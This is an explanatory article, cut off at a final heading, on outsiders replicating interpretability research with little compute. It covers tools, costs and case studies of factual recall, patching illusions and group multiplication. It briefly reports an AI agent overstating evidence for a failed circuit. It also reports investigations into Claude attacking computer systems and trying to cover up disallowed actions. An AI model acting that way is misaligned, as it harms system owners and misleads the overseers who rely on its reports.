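# Independent low-compute replication of interpretability research

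## What interpretability studies claim and what it means to replicate one

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, whose developers design the training procedure but do not choose the methods the trained network uses. A few laboratories have produced many of the best-known results, often on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In independent low-compute replication, outsiders try to retest those results with a personal computer or one rented graphics card.

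The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A competent model continues with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model from Anthropic.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from "Dallas" to the final "is". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there, so the state after layer 5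 is

x₅ = x₄ + a₅ + m₅

where a₅ is the attention output and m₅ the MLP output. This running list of numbers, x, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split the final state into contributions from single components, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to the whole enterprise.

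A model's activations are the numbers inside it during a run. They may contain features, which are directions or units inside the model that researchers take to stand for one concept each, such as Texas. Single neurons often make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis.

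A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull the overlapping concepts apart. It rewrites an activation x as a combination Dz, where the columns of D are candidate features and z records how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so the SAE pays a price both for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas". The label is an interpretation, and nothing in the training objective checks it. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and its predictions fell to the level of a model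 trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a relative of the SAE whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with a CLT gives a "replacement model", which researchers can use to graph which features raised which others on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin". A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. For a single prompt, they add correction terms and freeze the attention patterns so that the outputs match exactly. They warn that the replacement may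 still use different mechanisms from the original.

### Reading a model and intervening on it

Probes and lenses read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, such as whether the city in the prompt is in Texas. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from that layer, but later layers may never use it, and a flexible enough probe can score well even on meaningless labels. A study therefore needs a control, which is a comparison showing what result the method gives when the claimed effect is absent. The standard control for a probe is to train it again on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the original.

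Lenses turn a middle layer's state into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to that state, as though the middle layer were the last, and lists the top-scoring tokens. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the result as the candidates for the next token at that depth. The J-lens first multiplies the state by a matrix J, which represents the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer. This corrects for what later layers do on average. If "Texas" came near the top of either list halfway through the Dallas prompt, that would hint at an intermediate step but would not show that the answer depended on it.

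Researchers test dependence by intervening in the model. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, to change what the model does. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting features, demonstrates this on the Dallas prompt, where the user turns down two steps of the presumed reasoning to check the proposed circuit. In concept injection, researchers steer with a concept's direction and then ask the model whether it notices anything.

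Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from another input. Suppose a second prompt names Oakland, so that the right answer is Sacramento. The experimenter copies the activations of one component from the Oakland run into the Dallas run and computes

Δ = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run)

where F might be the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin". A large Δ is evidence that the component carries information on which the answer depends. It can mislead, because the patched state may be one that the model never reaches by itself.

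### Four claims in one

A typical study makes four claims of increasing reach.

| Claim | In the Dallas example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Texas" features are active, and suppressing them lowers the score of "Austin" | Running the procedure again |
| Mechanism | The model finds the state first and then the state's capital | An experiment that would come out differently if the model had simply memorised "Dallas, so Austin" |
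| Transfer | Other models take the same two steps | The same experiment on those models |
| Usefulness | Tracing such steps helps people predict, repair or monitor a model | A comparison with cheaper methods on that job |

Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. For the first two rows, Barez and colleagues point out that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Suppressing the "Texas" feature could spoil the answer even if that feature were only one of several routes to it.

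A dispute about factual memory shows how a measurement can stand while its interpretation falls. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers add noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restore clean activations at one place after another and record where the right answer returns. It is natural to infer that the model stores the fact at the layers where restoration works best. If so, those should also be the best layers at which to edit the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested that consequence with several editing methods. Once the analysis took account of which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success. Anyone could rerun the tracing, recover the same curves and be no closer to rescuing the inference. (The result does not reveal where the facts are. An edit might work by overriding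 a fact further along, without touching the place that holds it.)

Mechanism claims also depend heavily on analysts' choices. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, note that scoring a patching experiment by probabilities instead of raw scores can reverse the ranking of the important components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices at once and found that conclusions about circuits flipped at a rate of about 0.73. Fixing the metric, the most influential single choice, removed only about 0.14 of that. A second team can therefore follow good practice and still find a different circuit, which makes it harder to conclude that a claim failed to replicate.

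### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

A *reproduction* reruns a study with the same model, data and method to check whether it gives the same numbers. A *replication* tests the same claim with newly written code, new data or both. A *generalisation test* checks whether a claim made about one model or dataset holds for another. For the Dallas result, a reproduction would run the original code on the original model and prompt. A replication might use new code, or prompts about fifty other cities. A generalisation test would use a different model.

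These definitions stay close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), except that the Academies require a replication to collect its own data. In interpretability, new code should count as much as new data, because the object of study is a fixed file of parameters and a programming error alone can produce a striking result. Usage varies elsewhere, and slides by Allison (2019) quote a 2018 complaint that different groups use the terms "in utter contradiction with each other".

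The National Academies ask for consistency given the uncertainty inherent in the system, which leaves room for judgement about how close the numbers have to be. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), in which AI agents evaluated interpretability research, includes a case where the repeat found circuits that overlapped with the original ones. It therefore roughly matched the original on which components matter, but its correlation was 0.72 where the original had reported 0.66. The gap appeared in all three evaluation runs, which suggests an undocumented difference in procedure more than chance.

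A reproduction can confirm a measurement and little else. A replication is a stronger test of the proposed mechanism, particularly when the new data include cases where a rival explanation predicts a different outcome. A generalisation test checks whether the finding transfers to other models. If it doesn't, the finding may still be true of the original model, and researchers have no settled theory of when findings should transfer.

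### Who counts as independent, and what counts as low-compute

A check is independent if the people who do it neither wrote the original study nor work for the organisation that produced it, so employees of a rival laboratory qualify. For example, Goodfire, an interpretability company, has re-tested Anthropic's circuit tracing method on the "greater-than" task, in which a model reads that a war lasted from 1732 to 17-something and must supply the last two digits. Goodfire's staff do not work for Anthropic, but the company has a stake in the methods looking sound because its business is interpretability.

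Fellows' replications are harder to classify. Anthropic credits its open-source circuit-tracing library to two of its fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Both mentors co-wrote the original papers and the library's own paper, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), *circuit-tracer*. A replication by those four would not be independent, because sharing an author with the original rules that out, whatever the other affiliations. It could still be good evidence, since original authors know details that papers omit. A fellow working without any of them would be partly independent, since the fellow would not be an author of the original but would be paid by the laboratory that produced it.

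An outsider who only uses the library remains fully independent, but any bug in it will be in both the original study and the replication. Personal ties are also hard to avoid in a field this small. The paper by Sharkey and colleagues has coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and half a dozen universities.

Low-compute means feasible on a personal computer, one graphics card or a short cloud rental. A low-compute check may still rely on work that took far more compute. Training a set of CLTs for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 3,844 hours (160 days) on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, according to Barez and colleagues. Downloading a finished set and tracing a few prompts on a small model can be low-compute, but the outsider then has to trust the training, which is the most compute-intensive and least transparent step.

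### Why outside checks matter here

Explanations of neural networks are easy to believe, whether or not they are correct. A graph that runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is persuasive because it matches the way a person would solve the problem. According to Barez and colleagues, papers often show hand-picked examples and omit simple baselines, and current evaluation rewards persuasive explanations over ones that are faithful to the model. In an extreme case from *The Story is Not the Science*, an AI agent's report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. Someone who read only the report's prose would not have known that the circuit performed so poorly.

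Peer review filters some of this, but much of the influential work does not go through it in the usual way. Anthropic published both the Dallas study and *Circuit Tracing* on its own site. Review also has limits. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory mechanisms for the same network behaviour. A third paper, from 2025, found each partly right and traced the conflict to differences in experimental method.

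Nobody outside Anthropic can record the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so outsiders can neither reproduce nor replicate the internal result for it. They can only test whether the result generalises to other models. Ameisen and colleagues released implementation guidance and the code for their graph viewer to help others replicate the work, and Anthropic has since applied the open-source tools to multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which anyone can download. But an outsider who finds no "Texas" step in a model with two billion parameters cannot tell from that alone whether the original claim was wrong, the small model solves the problem differently, or the tools missed the step.

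## Open weights, shared tools and the cost of a replication

To look for a "Texas" step in a model they choose, outsiders need downloadable weights, code that reads and edits the model's activations, a trained dictionary or transcoder that splits those activations into features, and a viewer that helps them work out what each feature represents. All of these are available for free for several small models.

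### What a small team can download

An open-weight model spares the team the cost of training one. It also gives them access to activations, which commercial services do not return. Memory then limits which models they can run. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, needs about 5 GB, and a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte, spread over several machines, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). The paper also surveys 184 interpretability papers. Of those that had appeared since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models were available by then, so the paper suggests that engineering barriers were part of the reason researchers used weaker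 ones.

Software libraries lower some of those barriers. Without one, a researcher writes a "hook", a small function that interrupts the model at a chosen point, for each place they want to read or change. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, reimplements common model families with these access points built in. NNsight instead wraps existing models written in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show that activating three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes it write the opposite of what it otherwise would, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks and three with NNsight.

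NNsight can also run the experiment remotely. If the user sets "remote=True", the library converts the code into a graph of operations and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF runs the experiment inside the model and returns only the values the user asked to save. Because many users share one copy of the model, users don't have to rent the machines or wait for hundreds of gigabytes to load. The graph is an ordinary text file, which a second team could rerun without rebuilding the first team's set-up.

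Reusing trained dictionaries saves the most compute, because training one set of CLTs for Gemma 2 9B takes thousands of hours on an H100. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offers SAEs and per-layer transcoders for the Gemma 2 models. A per-layer transcoder predicts one MLP's output from its input, so it is simpler to train than a CLT. Hanna and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as well as CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The company BlueLightAI has published CLTs for two small Qwen3 models. Open dictionaries are much smaller than those used inside laboratories. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used six open sets of CLTs to test a claim about how Claude plans rhymes, and the largest set had 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million in the original study.

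Labelling features from scratch means running the dictionary over a large body of text. Neuronpedia stores the results and displays them in a browser. The site published its code and 4 terabytes of data in March 2025. By November 2026 it also covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Users can trace circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B without writing code. The circuit viewer's web address records which features an analyst selected and how they grouped them, so a second analyst can start from the same circuit. This is useful for a reproduction, but in a replication it may be better to choose the features afresh, because the first analyst's selection is part of what needs testing.

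### What laboratories release with their papers

Anthropic has released code for several of its methods, along with versions fitted to open models. The first large release was circuit-tracer in May 2025, about two months after the papers whose method it implements. It includes the tracing algorithm, the viewer and a way to intervene on features. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps most of their parameters on disk until they are needed. As a result, tracing Gemma 2 2B needs a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. The release also used other laboratories' work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Gemma Scope for the transcoders used for its Gemma graphs.

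Hanna and colleagues also published all the settings for one intervention, so anyone can repeat it and compare the numbers. On a Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to 10 times their value on the matching Oakland prompt, and restricted the change to layers 16 to 21. The top answer changed from "Austin" (0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303).

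Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) followed in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and a second copy to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

averaged over many activations, where V writes the text and R reads it. They released the training code and finished NLAs for several open models. A commenter in a Hacker News thread, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, lists models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The recipe is not entirely open, though. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, wrote for the purpose, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces "unknown biases".

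In July 2026 Anthropic published code for the J-lens with *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and Neuronpedia put up a demonstration on open models. The formula on the front page of the companion repository, *jacobian-lens*, gives a layer's average effect on the final layer. According to the notes with *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model, the code instead measures the effect on the second-to-last layer, skips the first four positions of each text, and averages within each text before averaging across texts. A team working only from the formula could therefore build a slightly different lens without knowing it. The front page describes the repository as "Not maintained and not accepting contributions", which gives everyone a fixed reference to compare against, but users who find an error must fix it in their own copies.

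Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released a revised lens, with code, in *Circuits Updates* that October. It includes a correction from a post on the forum LessWrong.

### What stays closed

None of these releases contains Claude or the dictionaries Anthropic trained on it. An NLA for Claude would be hard to publish because both of its halves start as copies of Claude.

Papers also omit numbers that would be easy to include. Jacopin notes that Anthropic's researchers gave no steering strength in the rhyme study and no baseline, meaning the probability of the target word before any intervention. Jacopin had to try eight strengths between 0.5 and 100, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model, the transcoder and the rhyme. This makes the replication weaker evidence either way, because a failure could be due to the wrong strength and a success could be due to the search. Without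 the baseline, readers also can't tell whether a large relative increase made the word likely. In one of Jacopin's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, steering made the target word 157 times more likely but still left its probability below one in 200,000.

Access to a closed model through its public interface is not always enough to replicate a result, even when the claim concerns only what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for a random odd one, and it often answered with an even number. They report that the effect depends on specific sampling parameters and that the experiment appears "non-replicable on the public API".

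More interpretability research may soon be impossible for outsiders to rerun. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations often depend on the model's activations when it acted, which only Anthropic can record. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can still test the methods on open models, and the NLA release shows that a tool from a safety audit can become public. But a method that works on Gemma could still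 have given the wrong explanation of an incident with Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic could rerun that analysis.

### What a replication costs

The cheapest real replication attempt, described in the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, used no graphics card. The writer had only an Intel Mac, which new versions of PyTorch no longer support, and so rewrote the J-lens to run on the CPU. The writer, a self-described beginner, used AI to help write all the code.

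| Hardware | Case | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Mac, processor only | *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*: J-lens on models of 124 and 355 million parameters | Fitting on 30 texts, later 150, against about 1,000 in the original |
| Free Google Colab session, 15 GB card | Hanna and colleagues: circuit tracing on Gemma 2 2B | No hardware to buy or rent |
| One 16 GB consumer card | Jacopin: rhyme planning in four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters | 3 to 4 minutes to scan a transcoder, seconds per steering strength, downloads of 17 to 41 GiB |
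| Two machines with eight H100s each | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B | 1.5 days |

The last case is the laboratory's own training run, but it shows what an independent retraining would need. Sixteen cards for 36 hours come to 576 GPU-hours, or about three days on a single rented machine with eight H100s if the work divides evenly. Rental prices differ between providers and change from month to month. At an assumed $3 per card per hour the bill would be

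576 × $3 = $1,728

and each further dollar on the hourly rate adds $576. This covers only the main training stage, with no allowance for failed runs, the preparatory stage or Claude's summaries. Downloading the finished NLA is far cheaper. The half that writes descriptions needs about 54 GB, which fits on one H100, so an afternoon of reading activations might cost $15 at the same rate. At that rate the set of CLTs for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $11,500 to train.

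For most small replications, then, hardware is a minor expense compared with the researcher's time, though coding agents are reducing that too. Cheap hardware also limits researchers to small models, which cannot do everything large ones can. Jacopin's base models (models without training as assistants) did not rhyme at all on bare prompts and reached 78% at best when given example lines first. Spending more on prompts would not have helped, because the models rhymed only within a narrow range of them.

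Researchers can also make a replication easy to check by publishing its saved outputs. Jacopin did this for every number, so a reader can recompute the tables in minutes without a graphics card.

### When many studies share the same tools

Sharing tools saves work but also spreads errors. If twenty teams use the same faulty library or the same poorly trained transcoder, their results may agree only because of the shared flaw, in which case they amount to one confirmation rather than twenty.

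Jacopin's own work includes a small-scale example. A transcoder is meant to take an MLP's input, but the code behind one of Jacopin's earlier papers fed it the residual stream from after the MLP. Three rhyme features appeared active, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. The steering results did not reveal the mistake, because steering uses a different part of the transcoder. Jacopin confirmed it by checking how well the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's actual output. With the correct input, the cosine similarity was 0.945 at layer 25 (1 means the same direction), while the wrong input gave a worse reconstruction than predicting zero everywhere.

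Other errors are harder to see. According to the notes to the Olmo lenses, reading a layer's input instead of its output yields the neighbouring layer's lens, which still matches the published one at a cosine similarity of 0.96, so most people would take the difference for noise. Jacopin also found that changing software versions moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical model parameters, and that a wrong assumption about how Qwen3 splits text made the code measure "self" instead of "myself".

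Trained components raise a related problem, since a bad one produces no error message. The community collection *jspace lenses* includes a Gemma 4 lens fitted on 100 prompts, and the Olmo lenses were fitted on 25 documents. Those may be enough, but a user who downloads the file has no reason to check. The problem looks more serious with transcoders. Steering with the CLTs from the circuit-tracer release raised the target word's probability to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but steering with BlueLightAI's standard ones never raised it above 0.000005 in Qwen3. Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. The comparison does not quite establish this, because each supplier's transcoders cover different model families. Either way, a team that had downloaded only one set would not have known that another could give such a different result.

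Reimplementing a method in new code can catch some errors but not all. Jacopin wrote an implementation in another programming language and compared it with circuit-tracer. All 90 of the top features checked were the same, with a relative error of at most about one in a million. This makes a mistake in the new code unlikely, but the comparison would not reveal a flaw in the transcoder file, which both programs load. The GPT-2 post describes two other good checks. Replacing the J-lens matrix with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, and small changes to the model's state had the effects that the computed matrix predicted. However, a lens that read the wrong side of a layer could pass both checks if the changes were made at the same wrong place.

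The better safeguard is a second method that does not depend on the suspect component. Activation patching requires another run of the same model but no dictionary or steering strength, so Jacopin added a patching experiment.

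## Rerunning results on the models they came from

When outsiders rerun an experiment on the model it came from, a different result can't be due to a different model, which leaves the data, the code, the method and the inference as possible causes. In the best-documented cases, the measurements mostly replicated but the explanation changed. For instance, some of the prompts had given away the answer, or a second mechanism predicted the same numbers.

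### Stored facts against contradicting text

A model given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studied what determines which answer two open models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, produce. It reported that information about the fact is located at the subject ("iPhone"), that information about the false answer is located at the attribute ("Google"), and that attention matters more than the MLPs. The outcome depended largely on a few attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. These heads mostly promoted or suppressed the copied word and did not affect recall.

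In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reran the original study on both of its models. They started from the original code, which they had to collect from several branches and partly repair. The final results took 57 hours on one H100, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5 hours. At $3 an hour, the total comes to about $290.

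The data had a problem before any analysis began. Ortu and colleagues had said that they kept only prompts the model completes correctly when the contradicting sentence is absent. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this held for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. They filtered again, and the main results came back. For each layer they computed

Δ = (score added to "Google") − (score added to "Apple")

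In GPT-2 small, Δ peaked at about 1.3 for attention and 0.7 for the MLPs, close to the original values. In Pythia, the words of the relation ("was developed by") influenced the factual answer more than the subject did, which contradicts one of the original paper's claims but matches its results.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied two GPT-2 small heads' attention to the attribute by five, and factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In the rerun by Dotsinski and colleagues, they rose from 5% to 46%. Dotsinski and colleagues call this intervention an "ablation", although it strengthens the heads, and in places they describe the two heads as the main promoters of the false answer. That description can't be right, because strengthening such heads would produce more false answers. Their results fit the opposite reading, that the heads suppress copying.

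That average also hid a difference between topics. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers. Nearly all of these were about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made the fact the more common answer in these two categories and in internet and telecoms, but the copied word was still more common in all the others. The subject had looked important at least partly because it contained the answer, and repeating the experiment on the same mix of prompts would not have revealed this. Dotsinski and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effect of the leaked answer from that of the change in topic or task. Comparing cars whose names include the maker with cars whose names don't would be one way to do so. They also tried a second dataset, but only 228 of its prompts were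 usable.

Changing the prompt's wording mattered about as much as strengthening the heads. With the second sentence rewritten as a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the fact on 50% of prompts without any intervention. The paper reports 94% when the heads were also strengthened, but that figure excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts on which the model gave neither the fact nor the copied word. As a share of all prompts, factual answers rose only from 50% to 64%, while copied answers fell from 2,171 to 175. So the heads do suppress copying, as Ortu and colleagues had proposed, but the model often gave another wrong answer instead of the fact.

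The same team also tested generalisation on Llama 3.1 8B, where interventions on the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not say why the effect was so small. Llama may distribute the mechanism across more heads, or the logit lens may work badly on it. Neither explanation was needed for the results on GPT-2 and Pythia.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

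Those prompts derive from COUNTERFACT, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper behind the dispute over factual memory. They used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that restoring clean activations did most to recover the correct answer in the middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. They inferred that these MLPs work like a lookup table, in which a "key" vector k represents the subject and the weight matrix W maps it to a "value" vector Wk that encodes the stored facts about it.

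Their editing method, ROME, tests this by rewriting one entry. To make the key k* return a new value v*, it sets

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), with u = C⁻¹k*

where C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs other entries as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. After a single edit of this kind the model writes as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The success looked like confirmation, since the researchers had found a place, changed it and seen the fact change.

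Hase, Bansal and colleagues undermined that reading in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared edits fact by fact, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found that some layers were good for editing almost any fact, regardless of where tracing had located it.

Hase and colleagues then tested the inference further. Editing replaces a fact and tracing restores one, so the two might have measured different things. They tried several new versions of the editing task, including one that closely imitates tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject. That version produced the strongest relationship they found, but the extra explained variance was still only the 3.2%.

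ROME still edits facts, and later work suggests that the location of an edit can matter if researchers identify it by a method other than causal tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components chosen for their effect on the output with edits to components that seemed to carry out the fact lookup. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question was reworded or the model was retrained on the old fact. The 2023 result is therefore evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer, but much weaker evidence against localisation in general.

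### A patch that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed a reason for the mismatch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They studied subspace patching, a finer version of activation patching that replaces only the part of a state lying along one direction. Researchers often use an optimiser to find the direction whose replacement changes the answer most, and then say that this direction carries the relevant information.

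A state of just two numbers, (p, q), shows how that can go wrong. Let p be 1 on prompts about Dallas and −1 on prompts about Oakland, but suppose that no later layer reads p. Later layers do read q, but q is 0 on both kinds of prompt. So neither number tells the rest of the network which city the prompt named. Now patch the Dallas run with the Oakland run along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2:

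(1, 0) + uuᵀ[(−1, 0) − (1, 0)] = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The diagonal patch has moved q from 0 to −1, which affects later layers and may change the answer. Patching p or q alone has no effect, because later layers don't use p and q is the same in both runs. The diagonal patch uses the difference in p to set q to a value it never normally takes. An analyst who saw the answer change would naturally but mistakenly conclude that u carries the city.

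MLPs leave plenty of room for misleading directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect what the layer writes. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in GPT-2 small on a well-studied task in which the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. They also found them for factual recall, and showed that patching along such a direction is closely related to a ROME edit. This could explain why Hase and colleagues saw edits succeed at layers that play little part in recalling the fact. On the names task, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that was not misleading, in a part of the model already known to carry the information.

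Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the criticized search method, published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. It argues that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes explanations most people would accept, even ones Makelov and colleagues themselves would call sound. It also argues that the illusions found in real models came from the particular way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply still credits their examples with moving the field forward.

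The first objection limits what anyone can conclude from the definition, but it doesn't affect the two-number example, which is simple arithmetic. An analyst can check for the problem by splitting a direction into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then patching with only the first part. If the effect remains, the patch did not create it in this way. If the effect disappears, the explanation is in doubt, though by the reply's argument it is not yet refuted.

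### Two algorithms for one multiplication table

Such doubts can remain even when a network is small enough to inspect completely. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group multiplication in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of rearranging a row of cards. Given two actions a and b, the network must output ab, the single action equivalent to doing b and then a.

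They proposed that the network represents each action by a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining actions. It multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores every candidate answer c by

score(c) = trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab. The evidence looked strong because the matrices' entries appeared in the weights and activations, the network's scores resembled the formula, and removing those components hurt performance.

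In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained similar networks on all 120 rearrangements of five items and all 720 of six, and reported a different algorithm. A coset, in the simplest case, is a set such as "every rearrangement that sends card 1 to place 2". According to the paper, hidden units respond to which cosets a and b belong to, and the output layer combines many of these responses to find the one answer consistent with all of them.

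An example with three cards shows how both accounts can fit the same evidence. Action b swaps the cards in places 2 and 3, and action a then swaps those in places 1 and 2. The combined action sends card 1 to place 2, card 2 to place 3 and card 3 to place 1. The matrix method writes each action as a 3 × 3 grid of zeros and ones that records which card goes where, then multiplies the grids and takes the trace. The coset method tracks where each card ends up and scores a candidate by how many cards it sends to the same place as the combined action does.

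| Candidate c | Sends cards 1, 2, 3 to places | Trace | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate forwards | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotate backwards | 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree for every choice of a and b, because the trace simply counts the cards that ab and c send to the same place. The network's outputs therefore cannot favour one method over the other. A probe would not help either. One entry of the matrix for ab equals 1 exactly when card 1 goes to place 2, so a probe that finds the matrix entry has also found the coset, and an experiment that deletes one deletes the other. To tell the methods apart, a researcher has to look at how individual hidden units combine a with b. (Real networks often use matrices whose entries are not all zeros and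 ones, so the match is looser than in this example.)

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the conflict in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The networks are approximately equivariant, so applying a group action to one input causes a matching shift in the scores. Their description uses both the matrices and the cosets.

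They also set a harder test than matching the scores. If an explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. For the rearrangements of five items, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The new explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This test is harder because scores can match even when an explanation misses part of the mechanism, while a proof has to account for the worst effect the missing part could have. By this standard, the new explanation is still incomplete for more than half of the networks.

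### A known circuit seen with a new tool

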